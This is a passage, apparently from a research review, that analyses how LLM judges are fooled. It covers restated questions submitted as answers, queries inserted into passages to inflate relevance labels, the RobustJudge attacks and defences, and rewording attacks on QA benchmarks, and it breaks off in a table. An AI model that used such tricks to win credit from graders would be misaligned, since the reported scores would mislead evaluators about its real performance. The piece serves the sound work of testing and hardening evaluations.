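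Their explanation of the failures also fits. They attribute missed attacks partly to judges that did not recognise the submission as a paraphrase of the question, and partly to judges that did not treat the false reference as true. Recognising the paraphrase matters because the prompt asks judges to do it. If detection depended only on whether the verdict changes with the reference, failing to recognise the paraphrase should hardly matter, since the rule would catch any text that a judge accepts under every reference, whatever the reason.

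The number of restated questions credited also suggests that the judges did not accept them both independently and at the same rate in the two gradings. If they had, GPT-4o would have credited about 24 and Gemma-12B about 95, but they credited 2 and 15. The judges may tend to accept the same restatements whatever the reference, or the longer prompt may raise the acceptance rate, as its wording invites. The counts are compatible with either explanation.

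Mistral-7B's results are evidence that obedience is not the full explanation. On the same assumptions, it would have credited about 104 restated questions, but it credited 265 because it often rejected answers in the counterfactual evaluation that it had accepted before. The prompt in that evaluation calls for a 1 more explicitly, so a judge that was following instructions should have accepted more answers. Confusion or noise seems to explain the weaker judges' behavior better.

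Each grading combines a wording with a reference, and Liu and colleagues tested only two of the four combinations.

| | True reference | False reference |
|---|---|---|
| First wording | Standard evaluation | Not run |
| Wording with "rephrased or paraphrased" | Not run | Counterfactual evaluation |

The most informative missing test uses the first wording with the false reference. If it flags about as many restated questions as the published method, changing the reference is enough and the extra words are unnecessary. If it flags far fewer, much of the method's detection depends on the extra words. The other missing test, which uses the longer wording with the true reference, would show how much the wording alone changes acceptance. Running both tests would take 3,600 more gradings per judge, as many as the original experiment would need if every submission went through both gradings.

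It would also help to repeat the whole design with a neutral wording that asks only whether the submission gives the same answer as the reference. That would show how much of the original problem remains without the drafting fault. Any restated questions that still passed would be stronger evidence that the judge really confuses restated questions with answers.

If the counterfactual prompt does work as a paraphrase detector, a simpler method might work too. In the Olympics example, all nine words of the restated question appear in the original question, as do eight of the ten words in the correct answer. A few lines of code that measure word overlap, with a threshold of 90%, would tell these two apart without a second call to a model. Liu and colleagues report no such test, so it is unknown whether this would hold up on all 600 questions. A more thorough rewording would easily evade the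 overlap check, but every attack in the experiment made a single minor change. Liu and colleagues describe these attacks as a baseline and leave more varied attacks and a comparison with human graders to later work.

### Repeating the query in a search result

A related experiment in search-engine research uses quite different instructions. To evaluate a search engine, researchers need to know how relevant each passage is to a query, and they increasingly ask a language model to label relevance without a reference answer. The usual scale runs from 0 to 3, where 0 means the passage has nothing to do with the query, 1 means it is related but doesn't answer the query, and 3 means it contains the exact answer. A passage should get no credit for merely repeating the query.

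Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, tested nine models with three prompts each. For each of 53 queries, they built a nonsense passage from 100 random words sampled from a collection of American English and inserted the query at a random position. The right label for these passages is 0. With the shortest prompt, GPT-4 labelled about 26% of them perfectly relevant. It made fewer of these errors with the other two prompts, and fewer when the words of the query were scattered through the passage.

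In another experiment, queries were inserted into real passages that both a human assessor and the model had already labelled non-relevant. This raised the labels more often than inserting queries into random words did, but usually only to 1. The passages came from search results for the same query, so they were harder to dismiss as non-relevant than random words.

In another version of the test, the passage opened with a claim that it was dedicated to the query and contained the exact answer. This worked less well than repeating the query, and most of the larger models still gave every nonsense passage a 0. Liu and colleagues found something similar in their early experiments with direct prompt injection, where open attempts to dictate the verdict had less effect than text that resembled the question.

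Alaofi and colleagues compared these errors with the usual test of a labelling model, its agreement with human assessors. Models and prompts with higher agreement tended to make smaller errors (correlation −0.68), but there were clear exceptions. The shortest prompt, for example, had good agreement but was considerably more vulnerable. Similarly, in the answer-grading experiment, GPT-4o-mini graded 98.5% of honest submissions correctly but accepted 98.2% of the restated questions.

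Evidence from natural documents is weaker. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, had Llama-3.1-8B judge Wikipedia articles that people had marked non-relevant. It wrongly called about 70% of the highest-ranked ones relevant. The probability it gave to "relevant" correlated only weakly with how well an article's words matched the query (0.26 and 0.28 on two sets of queries). Saha and colleagues present this weak correlation as contrary to the earlier finding.

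The conflict is smaller than it looks. Nobody inserted a query into these articles, and all of them ranked high in searches, so most probably shared many words with the query already. With less variation in overlap, a correlation is harder to detect. The model also accepted most of what it was given, much as LLaMA-3.1-8B accepted most wrong answers in the grading experiment. Its errors may come from general leniency, in which case they don't show that a stricter judge would be unaffected by a repeated question.

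A more recent controlled test separates repetition from meaning. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, took passages that both people and the model had labelled non-relevant, and added one sentence at the beginning. For the query "do goldfish grow", the sentence was one of three:

- an answer that avoided the words of the query, saying that "these orange cyprinids" keep growing throughout their lives
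- a statement that the words "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of word grouping
- the query itself

The judges were four small open models. When the real answer was added to a passage, most judges gave it a 1 or 2 and rarely a 3. When only the query was added, Gemma-3-4B gave most passages a 3, so it scored repeating the question higher than answering it. Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B were relatively robust to the added query. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the answers, since people rarely write about goldfish without using the word, but it shows that a repeated question can outweigh everything else in a passage.

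Yu and colleagues also tested whether a judge's confidence helps identify its mistakes and found that it barely does. On one set of queries, Gemma's average confidence was 0.987 when it correctly called a passage relevant and 0.989 when it did so wrongly. These figures cover ordinary passages without inserted queries, but they suggest that an operator is unlikely to be able to skip the second grading and just look for low-confidence verdicts.

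*Illusions of Relevance* (Tamber and Lin, 2025) provides the sharpest contrast with the answer-grading experiment, and it used the same dated version of GPT-4o as Liu and colleagues. Tamber and Lin put the query at the beginning, middle or end of unrelated or scrambled passages, and repeated it up to three times at the beginning. GPT-4o, which had accepted 95.8% of the restated questions as a judge of answers, gave a label of 2 or more to at most 0.2% of the passages in any arrangement. Llama-3.1-8B, which had accepted 87.2% of the restated questions, gave a 2 or more to at most 4.7% of the passages with an inserted query.

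GPT-4o can evidently tell that repeating a question doesn't answer it, at least under some conditions. The two tasks differ in several ways that could account for the gap. Tamber and Lin surrounded the query with irrelevant text, while a restated question is the entire submission. Their prompt, which they took from Alaofi and colleagues, reserves the top labels for passages that contain an answer and uses the label 1 for text that is related to the query but doesn't answer it, which fits a restated question well. In the standard evaluation, the judge has only two verdicts and is told to give a 1 if the text aligns with the question. The rules for those verdicts don't cover text that only restates the question.

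## Prompts that ask the judge directly whether it is being misled

An operator can close this gap by telling the judge what to do with a submission that contains no answer. The instruction can go into a separate call or into the grading prompt as an extra label. A model can also extract the answer from each submission before it is compared with the reference. These designs examine the submission itself, whereas counterfactual evaluation infers an attack from a pair of verdicts.

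### A separate detection call

A detection prompt contains the question and the submission and needs no reference answer. It might ask whether the submission states an answer to the question, right or wrong. If the question is "Which city hosted the 2002 Winter Olympics?", the judge should reply yes for both "The 2002 Winter Olympics were held in Salt Lake City" and "Denver", and the standard evaluation then decides which is correct. The judge should reply no for "In which city were the 2002 Winter Olympics held?", which only rewords the question, and that submission gets no credit.

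The judge's verdict depends heavily on the exact wording of the prompt. A restated question does "address" the original, so a judge given a prompt with that word would accept it. If the prompt asks whether the submitter is trying to mislead, the judge may not be able to tell from the text. "I don't know" is honest even though it is not an answer, and a weak model may repeat the question without any plan to deceive. An operator who only wants to withhold credit can leave intent out of the prompt.

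Suppose the judge accepts a submission with probability s, and the detection call independently flags it with probability d. The submission then earns credit with probability s(1 − d). This is the formula for counterfactual evaluation with d in place of f, so which method is better depends on their measured error rates.

The two methods fail in different cases. Counterfactual evaluation can raise a false alarm when the false reference happens to overlap with the true one, an error a detection call can't make. But if a submission says "Denver" and adds text that makes the judge accept it against any reference, counterfactual evaluation would flag it, while a judge asked only whether the text states an answer will pass it.

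Detection calls may still fail on yes/no questions, because a judge that mistakes a restated question for a claim, as GPT-3.5-turbo did with the question about marrying a cousin, may also report that the text states an answer.

### A third label

SimpleQA's grading prompt has the judge label non-answers "not attempted" in the same call that grades the answer. In SimpleQA Verified, its 2025 successor, this label covers responses that seek credit without choosing an answer, whether by restating the question or by listing several candidates.

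A third label for restated questions works only if the rule for "correct" excludes them by requiring the submission to state the reference answer. If someone added the label to the standard prompt of Liu and colleagues without changing its rule about aligning with the question, a restated question would satisfy the rules for both labels, and the judge would have to pick one.

A third label, "not attempted", also changes how restating questions affects a system's score. Suppose a system answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and restates the other 60. If the judge marks all 60 as not attempted, the system is right on 40% of all questions and 100% of those it attempted, so SimpleQA's F-score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.57. If the system had guessed wrongly on the 60, both shares would be 40% and the F-score would be 0.40. Restating a question therefore scores better than a wrong guess,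 but the same as saying "I don't know".

For the same reason, the "not attempted" label doesn't identify cheats. An organiser who wants to find them has to read the submissions given that label or add a fourth label for restated questions. A fourth label adds one more distinction the judge can get wrong, though confusing "restated" with "not attempted" wouldn't affect the share of questions answered correctly.

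The nearest measured evidence is Tamber and Lin's search experiment, where a comparable label may have helped GPT-4o to see through inserted queries.

### Extracting the answer first

With extraction, a model reads the submission and returns only the final answer, or "none" if there isn't one. A program or a judge then compares this answer with the reference. The model should return "Salt Lake City" for the full sentence about the Olympics and "none" for the restated question, and "none" matches no reference.

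However, the extractor may answer the question itself. If it receives "In which city were the 2002 Winter Olympics held?" and an instruction to give the final answer, it might return "Salt Lake City", which would turn the attack into a perfect answer. Withholding the reference doesn't prevent this, because the model can use knowledge from its training.

A program can guard against this by checking that the extracted words occur in the submission. "Salt Lake City" doesn't occur in the restated question, so the program would discard it. This check works well for names and dates but less well for yes/no questions. An honest answer might read "Such marriages are legal", and the extractor should then return "yes" even though that word isn't in the submission.

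The answering system can also mark its own final answer, which saves the extraction call. But models often break the required format, and an attacker can put the restated question after the marker. Exact match would reject the restated question, but a judge might accept it.

Extraction also helps by discarding padding. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant, repetitive text to one flawed response and sent it to PAI Judge, a grading service from Alibaba Cloud. As the padding grew, the overall score moved between about 4 and 8 out of 10. They warn against generalising from this single case.

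The table gives the label that each design should produce. These are the intended results, not measurements.

| Submission | Separate call: does it state an answer? | Third-label prompt | Extracted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The 2002 Winter Olympics were held in Salt Lake City." | Yes, then graded correct | Correct | "Salt Lake City" |
| "Denver" | Yes, then graded wrong | Incorrect | "Denver" |
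| "I don't know" | No | Not attempted | None |
| "In which city were the 2002 Winter Olympics held?" | No | Not attempted | None |

### How a plain detection call performed in RobustJudge

Li and colleagues built RobustJudge, a framework for attacking judges and testing defences. They had a weak model write deliberately poor responses to tasks in translation, summarisation, programming, reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge, and people checked that the responses were poor. They altered these responses with 15 attack methods. Eight methods follow a fixed procedure, such as adding an instruction to the judge or a claim that the grading is already finished. The other seven search automatically for wording that raises the score. None of the 15 methods involves submitting a reworded copy of the task as the response.

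The current version of the paper tests eight defences. Three try to detect attacks:

- a filter that flags text with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model finds improbable
- a version of that filter that scores the text in windows of five sentences
- a plain detection call to a language model

The other five change what the judge reads. Re-tokenization randomly splits rare words into smaller pieces, to break up attacks that depend on exact wording. The rest put markers around the submission, repeat the task before and after it, warn the judge about manipulation, or separate instructions from data using a method called StruQ. The paper's first version did not include StruQ, so it had seven defences, and it had 12 judge models instead of the current 13. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) still gives the number of models as 12.

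On translation tasks, 27.33% of attacks still succeeded against the plain detection call, which also wrongly flagged 33.33% of honest inputs. Li and colleagues combine the two failure rates into one figure. For this defence it is 30.33%, which equals the average of the two rates and was the lowest among the eight defences. Re-tokenization cut attack success further, to 16.79%, but preserved only 29.67% of the judge's usefulness on honest inputs. Its combined figure, calculated the same way, would be about 43.6%. The markers, the repeated task and the warning preserved more than 92% of usefulness but gave little protection.

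The detection call had the best balance of the options tested, but all of them performed poorly. If an answering system got 60 of 100 questions right and the detector flagged a third of its correct answers, the system would lose credit for 20 of them. Counterfactual evaluation with GPT-4o or o1 raised far fewer false alarms in the experiment with restated questions. The tasks and attacks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the false-alarm rate from the translation tasks is too high for any benchmark.

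The 27.33% is also not the share of attacks that the detector missed, because some undetected attacks fail. When a judge scores one response at a time, RobustJudge counts any rise in score beyond the measured change in quality as a success, even if the response still gets a low score. GPT-5 had an average attack success rate of 82.82% by this standard, although its scores typically changed little. When a judge compares two responses, an attack succeeds if the judge doesn't choose the reference.

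What matters most for restated questions is the wording of the detection prompt. The version printed in the first edition of the paper asks whether the text is trying to override the evaluation task or insert unintended instructions. For "In which city were the 2002 Winter Olympics held?", the accurate reply is no. A judge that followed this prompt perfectly would let every restated question through, so the RobustJudge figures say very little about how well a detection prompt would catch them. The perplexity filters would probably miss them too, since a restated question is ordinary English. (It is also usually one sentence long, so the windowed filter would score the same text as the plain one.)

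RobustJudge includes one kind of non-answer, an empty response. In the first version, five judges scored 30 translations, and replacing the poor translation with an empty response raised the average score by 4.5 to 6.3 points on a ten-point scale, depending on the judge. When the same judges compared the empty response with a reference translation, none failed to prefer the reference in more than 20% of comparisons, and four of the five failed in under 7%. These figures are rough because they come from only 30 translations, but they suggest that a judge needs either a reference beside the response or an explicit rule for non-answers.

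Al Masoud and colleagues describe a similar weakness in judges that check answers during the training of other models. In up to 80–90% of cases, the judges wrongly approved inputs as trivial as a punctuation mark or a stock phrase that introduces an explanation. These inputs contain no instruction to the judge, so asking it to look for instructions would miss them, but asking it whether the text states an answer should catch them.

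Attackers may also adapt. Li and colleagues did not test attackers who know which defence they face, which they name as a limitation. In another experiment that Al Masoud and colleagues summarise, attacks succeeded 32% to 67% of the time against individual defences and 10% to 19% of the time against committees of seven different models. Such a committee multiplies the cost of grading by seven.

### How much the grading template matters

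The surrounding prompt can affect robustness as much as any added defence. Al Masoud and colleagues report that the choice of template alone can shift robustness in RobustJudge by up to 40 percentage points. The average shifts in the current results are consistent with that, and the shifts for individual attacks are larger. The table gives the share of comparisons in which a judge failed to choose the reference translation, averaged over three attacks.

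| Judge | Vanilla template | Arena-Hard template | Google Vertex template | Optimised template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 11.0% | 2.1% | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 61.7% | 44.3% | 17.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 13.0% | 1.1% | 42.8% | 1.1% |

For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the average ranged from 1.1% to 42.8%. Against the attack that makes grading look finished, this judge failed in no comparisons with the Arena-Hard template but in 73.3% with Google's. Of the three existing templates, Arena-Hard was the safest for LLaMA-3.1-8B but the least safe for Mistral-7B, so none was safest for every judge.

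Li and colleagues made the optimised template by replacing one component of Arena-Hard at a time and keeping the changes that reduced failures. They tuned it with one judge, OpenChat-3.5, against one attack, on translation between Chinese and English. Their figures don't fully support their conclusion that it consistently outperforms the existing templates. The template helped Mistral-7B a great deal, but OpenChat-3.5, the judge used for the tuning, did worse with it than with Arena-Hard or Google's template.

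The optimised template also keeps Arena-Hard's instruction that the judge write its own response before judging. In factual grading, this would bring the judge's own knowledge into a comparison that should depend on the reference. An operator who reuses a detection prompt that worked with one judge also has little reason to expect the same error rates from another.

### Checks that need no judge

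A program can look for signs of a restated question, such as a high share of words in common with the original question. A threshold of 90% was enough for the Olympics example. In another example, from Liu and colleagues, "On what date was the Declaration of Independence officially signed?" becomes "What was the date on which the Declaration of Independence was officially signed?" Of the 13 words in the reworded version, 12 occur in the original, or 92%, which only just exceeds the threshold.

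The looser paraphrase "Which city hosted the Winter Olympics of 2002?" shares a smaller proportion of its words with the original question than the correct answer does, so any overlap threshold that flags the paraphrase also flags the correct answer.

Honest answers can also overlap completely with the question. "You can marry your cousin in Australia" answers "Can you marry your cousin in Australia?" using exactly the same words. The same happens when a question offers a choice, such as whether the Games took place in Salt Lake City or Denver, and the system replies "Salt Lake City".

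A program can also check whether the submission is itself a question by looking for a question mark or the word order of a question. This separates the two sentences about cousins, which word overlap cannot do. But some correct answers are questions, such as the title *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, and a chatbot may end a good answer by asking whether the user wants more detail. Flagging only submissions that have both high overlap and the form of a question would avoid most of these false alarms, but would still miss the looser paraphrase.

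A program can also check whether an answer contains the expected type of information. If a question begins "In which city", software that recognises place names would find a city in "Denver" but not in a restatement of the question. This works however much the attacker rewords the question, as long as the rewording adds no name. The program must ignore names already in the question, or a restatement of "Which city hosted the Winter Olympics after Nagano?" would pass because Nagano is a city.

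That exclusion causes trouble in arithmetic because the right answer may be a number in the problem. Questions that call for a full sentence, as many in TruthfulQA do, have no answer type that a program could easily recognise. For yes/no questions, looking for "yes" or "no" would stop most restated questions but also reject answers such as "It is legal". A type check is therefore most useful for short factual questions about names, places and dates.

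### Calls per answer and missing comparisons

The table shows the number of language-model calls for 100 answers, 60 of which the standard evaluation accepts. The detection call, like the counterfactual evaluation, can skip rejected answers.

| Design | Calls per answer | Calls for 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard evaluation alone | 1 | 100 |
| Third label in the grading prompt | 1 | 100 |
| Standard evaluation plus checks by a program | 1 | 100 |
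| Extraction, then exact match | 1 | 100 |
| Extraction, then a judge | 2 | 200 |
| Detection call on every answer, plus grading | 2 | 200 |
| Detection call on accepted answers only | 1 or 2 | 160 |
| One counterfactual evaluation of accepted answers | 1 or 2 | 160 |
| Three counterfactual evaluations of accepted answers | 1 or 4 | 280 |

Counterfactual evaluation also needs a model call to generate each false reference, but the operator can do this once per question and reuse it for every system. The perplexity filters in RobustJudge don't require the judge to generate any text. The plain filter scores both the submission and the reference for each answer, and needs a model whose word probabilities are accessible.

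An operator could use a program to pick out accepted answers that share most of their words with the question, and send only those to a detection call. If the program picked out 10 of the 60, the total would be 110 calls. The threshold for shared words could then be low, since a false alarm by the program would add one call but would not make the system lose credit.

Researchers have measured only some of these alternatives. Liu and colleagues compared grading once with grading twice on restated questions. Li and colleagues compared a detection call with perplexity filters and changes to the prompt, but on attacks other than restated questions. A limited search found no experiment that used restated questions in answer grading to test a detection prompt, a third label, extraction or a judge-free check, and none that compared any of these methods with counterfactual evaluation.

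The 1,800 submissions from the original experiment would be enough to start with. A third-label prompt would take 1,800 calls per judge, and a detection call on every submission would take another 1,800. The programmatic checks would take none. The set would also need looser paraphrases, because near-copies make the word-overlap check look more effective than it is. It would also need honest abstentions such as "I don't know", which the original set lacks and which a detection prompt may well mistake for attacks.

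## Experiments in which the question is reworded before it is answered

A different answer to a reworded question is a sign of error only if both wordings have the same meaning. Several prominent experiments included only a loose check of this, or none, so their results are harder to interpret than their headline figures suggest.

### From new syntax to new words

Automated rewording attacks predate chatbots. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (2018), Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues trained a network to paraphrase a sentence using a given grammatical structure. Some paraphrases caused trained language models to make mistakes, and adding paraphrases to the training data made the models more robust to changes in syntax.

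Later attacks on question answering often left the question alone and edited the passage in which the system looks for the answer. Li, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Deceiving Question-Answering Models*, describe an attack of 2022 called TASA as working mainly on the sentences that contain the answer. Their own method, QA-Attack, replaces single words. It scores each word of the passage by how much attention a model pays to it, and by how far the log-probability of the answer falls when the word is deleted:

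I = log P(a | q, C) − log P(a | q, C without the word)

Here, a is the answer, q is the question and C is the passage. In the basic setting, QA-Attack adds each word's two scores, picks the five highest-scoring words and has BERT, an older Google language model, suggest two replacements for each. On SQuAD 1.1, the attack cut the token F1 of the model T5 from 88.9 to 4.67.

However, BERT proposes words that fit the gap, and these need not be synonyms. In one printed example, the question is "Who ruled the Duchy of Normandy?" and the edit changes "Richard I" to "William I" in the passage. The model's answer changes from "The French crown" to "William I of Normandy". The old answer was already doubtful, since the passage mentions the French crown only as a party to the treaty that created the duchy. Counting this as a successful attack treats the new answer as an error even though it agrees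 with the edited passage. In the published version of the paper, Li, Ni and colleagues state that human perceptibility was not a focus and defend evaluating attacks without human raters, so their success rates don't separate such cases from real errors.

### Three jobs for the judge

The same problem arises when the edit is to the question. A judge can help in three ways:

- The meaning check compares the original question with the reworded one, without looking at any answer.
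- Grading compares the candidate answer with the reference answer, which belongs to the original question.
- Matching decides which of the two questions the candidate answer fits.

*MultiQ&A* (Cho and Watson, 2025) includes a rewording that shows why all three matter. The original science question, "What are found in moist forests that break down decaying plant material?", asks for an organism. One of its rewordings, "In what type of forests can we find organisms that decompose rotting plant material?", asks for a kind of forest. Suppose the reference answer is "fungi". The candidate answers below are invented.

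| Candidate answer | Fits the original? | Fits the rewording? | Grade against "fungi" | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fungi" | Yes | No | Correct | The system answered a question it did not receive |
| "Tropical rainforests" | No | Yes | Wrong | The system did its job and the rewording changed the question |
| "Fungi, which live in damp forests" | Yes | Yes | Correct | The rewording did no visible harm |
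| "Sunlight" | No | No | Wrong | The system made a mistake |

Grading alone doesn't distinguish "Tropical rainforests" from "Sunlight", although only "Sunlight" is a mistake. It also gives full credit to "Fungi", which is a strange answer to a question about forests. A system that gives this answer may have memorised the benchmark, or it may have interpreted the reworded question as a garbled version of a more sensible one. Even "Sunlight" counts against the system's robustness only if the system answered the original question correctly, since otherwise it may lack knowledge of the subject.

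If the rewording kept the meaning, a correct and complete answer should fit both questions or neither. When the matching verdict is "only one", the meaning check may have missed a change in meaning, or the judge may have matched the answer incorrectly.

### How a changed question becomes an error

The meaning check decides what the other two jobs can show. Take a system that answers every original question correctly. Let d be the share of rewordings that change the right answer, and e the share of the remaining rewordings on which the system errs because of the wording. Let c be the share of changed questions on which the system's answer disagrees with the old reference. The measured error rate is then

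(1 − d) × e + d × c.

With invented values of d = 5%, e = 3% and c = 100%, the measured rate is 7.85%. The experimenter would report that rewording causes errors on almost 8% of questions, when the true rate on faithful rewordings is 3%.

A system can lower c only by giving the old answer to the new question, as a system that had memorised the benchmark might. Unnoticed changes of meaning therefore tend to favour systems that ignore the wording over those that read it carefully, and a robustness test is meant to do roughly the opposite.

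### Nearly two million rewordings

Cho and Watson ran by far the largest of these experiments. They had gpt-3.5-turbo rewrite each of 376,201 questions in five "radically different ways". The same model then answered each original and its five rewordings in separate calls, producing about 2.26 million answers. The questions were extractive (the model finds the answer in a passage), multiple-choice (it picks an option) or free-form (it sees only the question).

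| Format | Original correct | Rewordings correct, on average | All six versions correct | At least one version correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 92.1% | 86.2% | 69.0% | 97.4% |
| Multiple choice | 76.3% | 70.9% | 47.4% | 91.6% |
| Free-form | 55.9% | 50.3% | 32.9% | 67.3% |
| All questions | 68.6% | 63.0% | 44.3% | 79.4% |

(Cho and Watson print the average over all six versions. The column for the rewordings alone follows from it. For all questions, it is (6 × 63.9 − 68.6) / 5 = 63.0.)

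The most alarming result is for all six versions, where accuracy falls from 68.6% to 44.3%. But the model ran at a temperature of 1.0, so its answers would have varied even if it had received the same wording six times. A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, gets it right six times in a row only 53% of the time. Cho and Watson report no control that isolates the effect of rewording, which would require asking each original question six times and comparing the share answered correctly every time with the 44.3%.

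The average drop of 5 to 6 points is more informative, because random variation affects originals and rewordings alike. It is also similar in all three formats, so a passage or a list of options seems to raise the model's accuracy without making it less sensitive to wording. (Cho and Watson, who look mainly at the worst case and at agreement between answers, conclude that context does help.)

Changes in meaning could still explain much of the drop. If the model always loses credit when a rewording changes the right answer, such rewordings would have to make up about 8% of the total (5.6 / 68.6) to produce the whole drop. Cho and Watson instructed the model to vary the wording radically and report no check of individual rewordings.

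The paper prints 50 rewordings of ten questions. At a rate of 8%, four of them would change the question's meaning. The one about forests clearly does. Another replaces the man after whom Atchison County was named with "the person who gave the name", which could mean whoever chose it. The question "What did the word 'posh' originally stand for?" suggests that the word began as an acronym, but several of its rewordings ask only about its original meaning or etymology. This matters because the question comes from TruthfulQA, which is designed to elicit false beliefs, and the rewordings may remove the misleading suggestion. A strict reader could count four changes of meaning in these examples alone, but they are not a random sample, so they can't give a rate for the whole set.

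### Health questions in eight styles

Rahman and Lybarger (2025), in *Evaluating Health Question Answering Under Readability-Controlled Style Perturbations*, checked the meaning of a sample of the reworded questions. Their benchmark, SPQA, starts from questions that people posted on Reddit and experts answered. GPT-4o rewrote 350 of them in eight styles: four reading levels from elementary to graduate school, formal and informal language, and layperson and domain-expert language. Ten models answered all 3,150 versions, including the originals. GPT-4o then scored each answer from 1 to 3 for correctness, completeness, coherence and fluency, and "linguistic adaptability" (how well the answer's style suits the question).

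The judge saw the reworded question, the model's answer and the expert's answer to the original question. The table shows correctness, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, for the best model of each family. Each drop is an average over three styles, calculated from the printed results.

| Model | Original questions | Drop in simple styles (elementary, informal, layperson) | Drop in specialised styles (graduate, formal, expert) |
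|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-32B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Phi-4 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The models did worse with specialised language than with simple language, which may be surprising because they were trained on a great deal of medical text. Rahman and Lybarger suggest that training on neutral, well-formed web text makes models less able to handle other styles.

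To validate the rewordings, five people with training in health informatics examined 120 of them, 15 in each style, without knowing which style GPT-4o had aimed for. They found the meaning fully kept in 86.7%, partly kept in 12.5% and lost in 0.8%, so 16 of the 120 had lost at least some meaning. Rahman and Lybarger summarise this as meaning preserved in over 99% of cases, which counts the partial losses as successes.

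If the same share of the benchmark's rewordings lost something, and every such loss reduced an answer's correctness to zero, the distilled Llama model's score would fall by about 0.08 (13.3% of 0.62). That would account for its drop in every style except the expert one, where it fell by 0.11. But a partial loss will rarely make an answer completely wrong, so the actual effect may be closer to half that. The expert rewordings may also have lost something more often than the others, but 15 examples would be too few to tell.

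The printed example shows how a detail can be partly lost. The original question, at 364 words, mentions a foot that was severed in an accident two decades ago and reattached. The elementary-school version, at 96 words, says that the mother "hurt her foot and leg" a long time ago. A doctor would probably want to know about the reattachment. A model given only the shorter version can't take it into account, yet the judge compares the model's answer with that of an expert who could.

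There is another reason to doubt the drops. Rahman and Lybarger write that correctness and completeness fell most and that coherence stayed relatively stable, but in their table coherence fell more than correctness on average for all four of these models. It is odd that rewording a question would reduce the fluency of a model's answer more than its accuracy. Perhaps GPT-4o, the judge, lowered all its scores together when the question, answer and expert answer did not fit together well. In that case, some of the measured drop in correctness would come from the judge, whose agreement with human graders was only moderate.

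### Edits aimed at one model

An ordinary rewording may lower all models' scores by about the same amount, leaving their ranking unchanged. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Orlova and colleagues (2025) looked for edits that lower one model's score but not its competitors'. They used 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and edited the question or the instruction but never the four options. The model answers with a single letter, so no judge was needed to grade the answers.

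Their most effective attack is BAE, which replaces words with suggestions from BERT. The plain version searches for an edit that makes the target model choose a wrong option. The selective version accepts an edit only if the target model is wrong and the other two models are right. The search had access to the probabilities the models gave each option, so it had far more information than an outsider would have about a commercial system.

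| Target and version | Mistral-7B (0.59 before) | Qwen2-7B (0.74 before) | Llama-3.1-8B (0.69 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, plain | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Mistral-7B, selective | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2-7B, plain | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2-7B, selective | 0.51 | 0.47 | College chemistry only |

The selective search worked as intended when Mistral-7B was the target. Mistral-7B lost 13 points, Qwen2-7B lost none and Llama-3.1-8B gained 2. When Qwen2-7B was the target, it fell from first place to below Mistral-7B, which it had led by 15 points. Mistral-7B also lost 8 points, although the selective rule should have protected it.

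The table leaves out the selective runs against Llama-3.1-8B because Dubrovsky and colleagues had results for only one subject, college chemistry, and compared them with accuracy on the full set. The reported drop of 0.37 for that model therefore mixes the effect of the attack with the difficulty of chemistry.

Misspellings did less damage than replaced words in most runs. Dubrovsky and colleagues also tried whole-sentence paraphrases, which are closer to the rewordings in the other experiments. They had a model propose five paraphrases of each question, then trained it further on those that misled the target model without changing the other models' answers. After three rounds, the accuracy of the target, Qwen2.5-7B, had fallen from 0.81 to 0.71. Raising the target's accuracy was harder. They could raise it to 0.86, but only with paraphrases that also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from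 0.64 to 0.48.

The word-replacement search tried many edits on the same models and questions it was scored on, and kept those that worked. These figures therefore show that someone with access to the models can find harmful edits, but not how far an ordinary paraphrase would move a ranking.

It is less clear that the edits kept the meaning. Dubrovsky and colleagues used automatic constraints on meaning and grammar and report no human check. They observe that many successful edits inserted out-of-place words, such as "altitude" in a technical question. They also note that paraphrases often drifted from the original when they relaxed the requirement that the other models stay stable.

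Requiring two other models to still choose the old answer offers some protection, because an edit that passes probably hasn't changed the question completely. But the two models may overlook a change that the target notices. For example, one original question asks for "an example of the use of a device" on the Internet of Things, and one paraphrase asks which device is an example of the technology in use. If the options describe uses rather than devices, a careful reader may hesitate over the paraphrase, while a careless one picks the expected option.

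### Success rates after a meaning check

Results can be inflated when no one checks whether a rewording kept the original meaning. The best measurement of this effect comes from a neighbouring field, fact checking, where an attacker rewords a false claim so that an automatic verifier no longer rejects it. In *AtomEval*, Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 400 false claims from a standard dataset. GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B each rewrote every claim in five ways, giving 4,000 rewrites, and two verifiers judged them against fixed evidence. The study tested claims rather than questions, so its figures can't be transferred directly, but the same logic applies.

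One claim is that the film *Reign Over Me* was made in 2010, but the evidence gives 2007. Mistral-7B changed the year to 2007 when it reworded the claim, and the verifier stopped rejecting it. The usual attack success rate counts this as a successful attack, even though the rewording corrected the mistake.

AtomEval breaks the original claim into small statements, each with a subject, a relation, an object and any modifiers that affect its truth, such as dates, quantities or negations. An entailment model then tests whether each statement still follows from the rewrite, and separate rules check details such as dates and quantities. The rewrite passes only if every original statement is preserved. The corrected success rate counts only rewrites that pass this check and change the verifier's verdict.

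| Kind of rewrite | Rewriter | Verifier | Usual success rate | After the meaning check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
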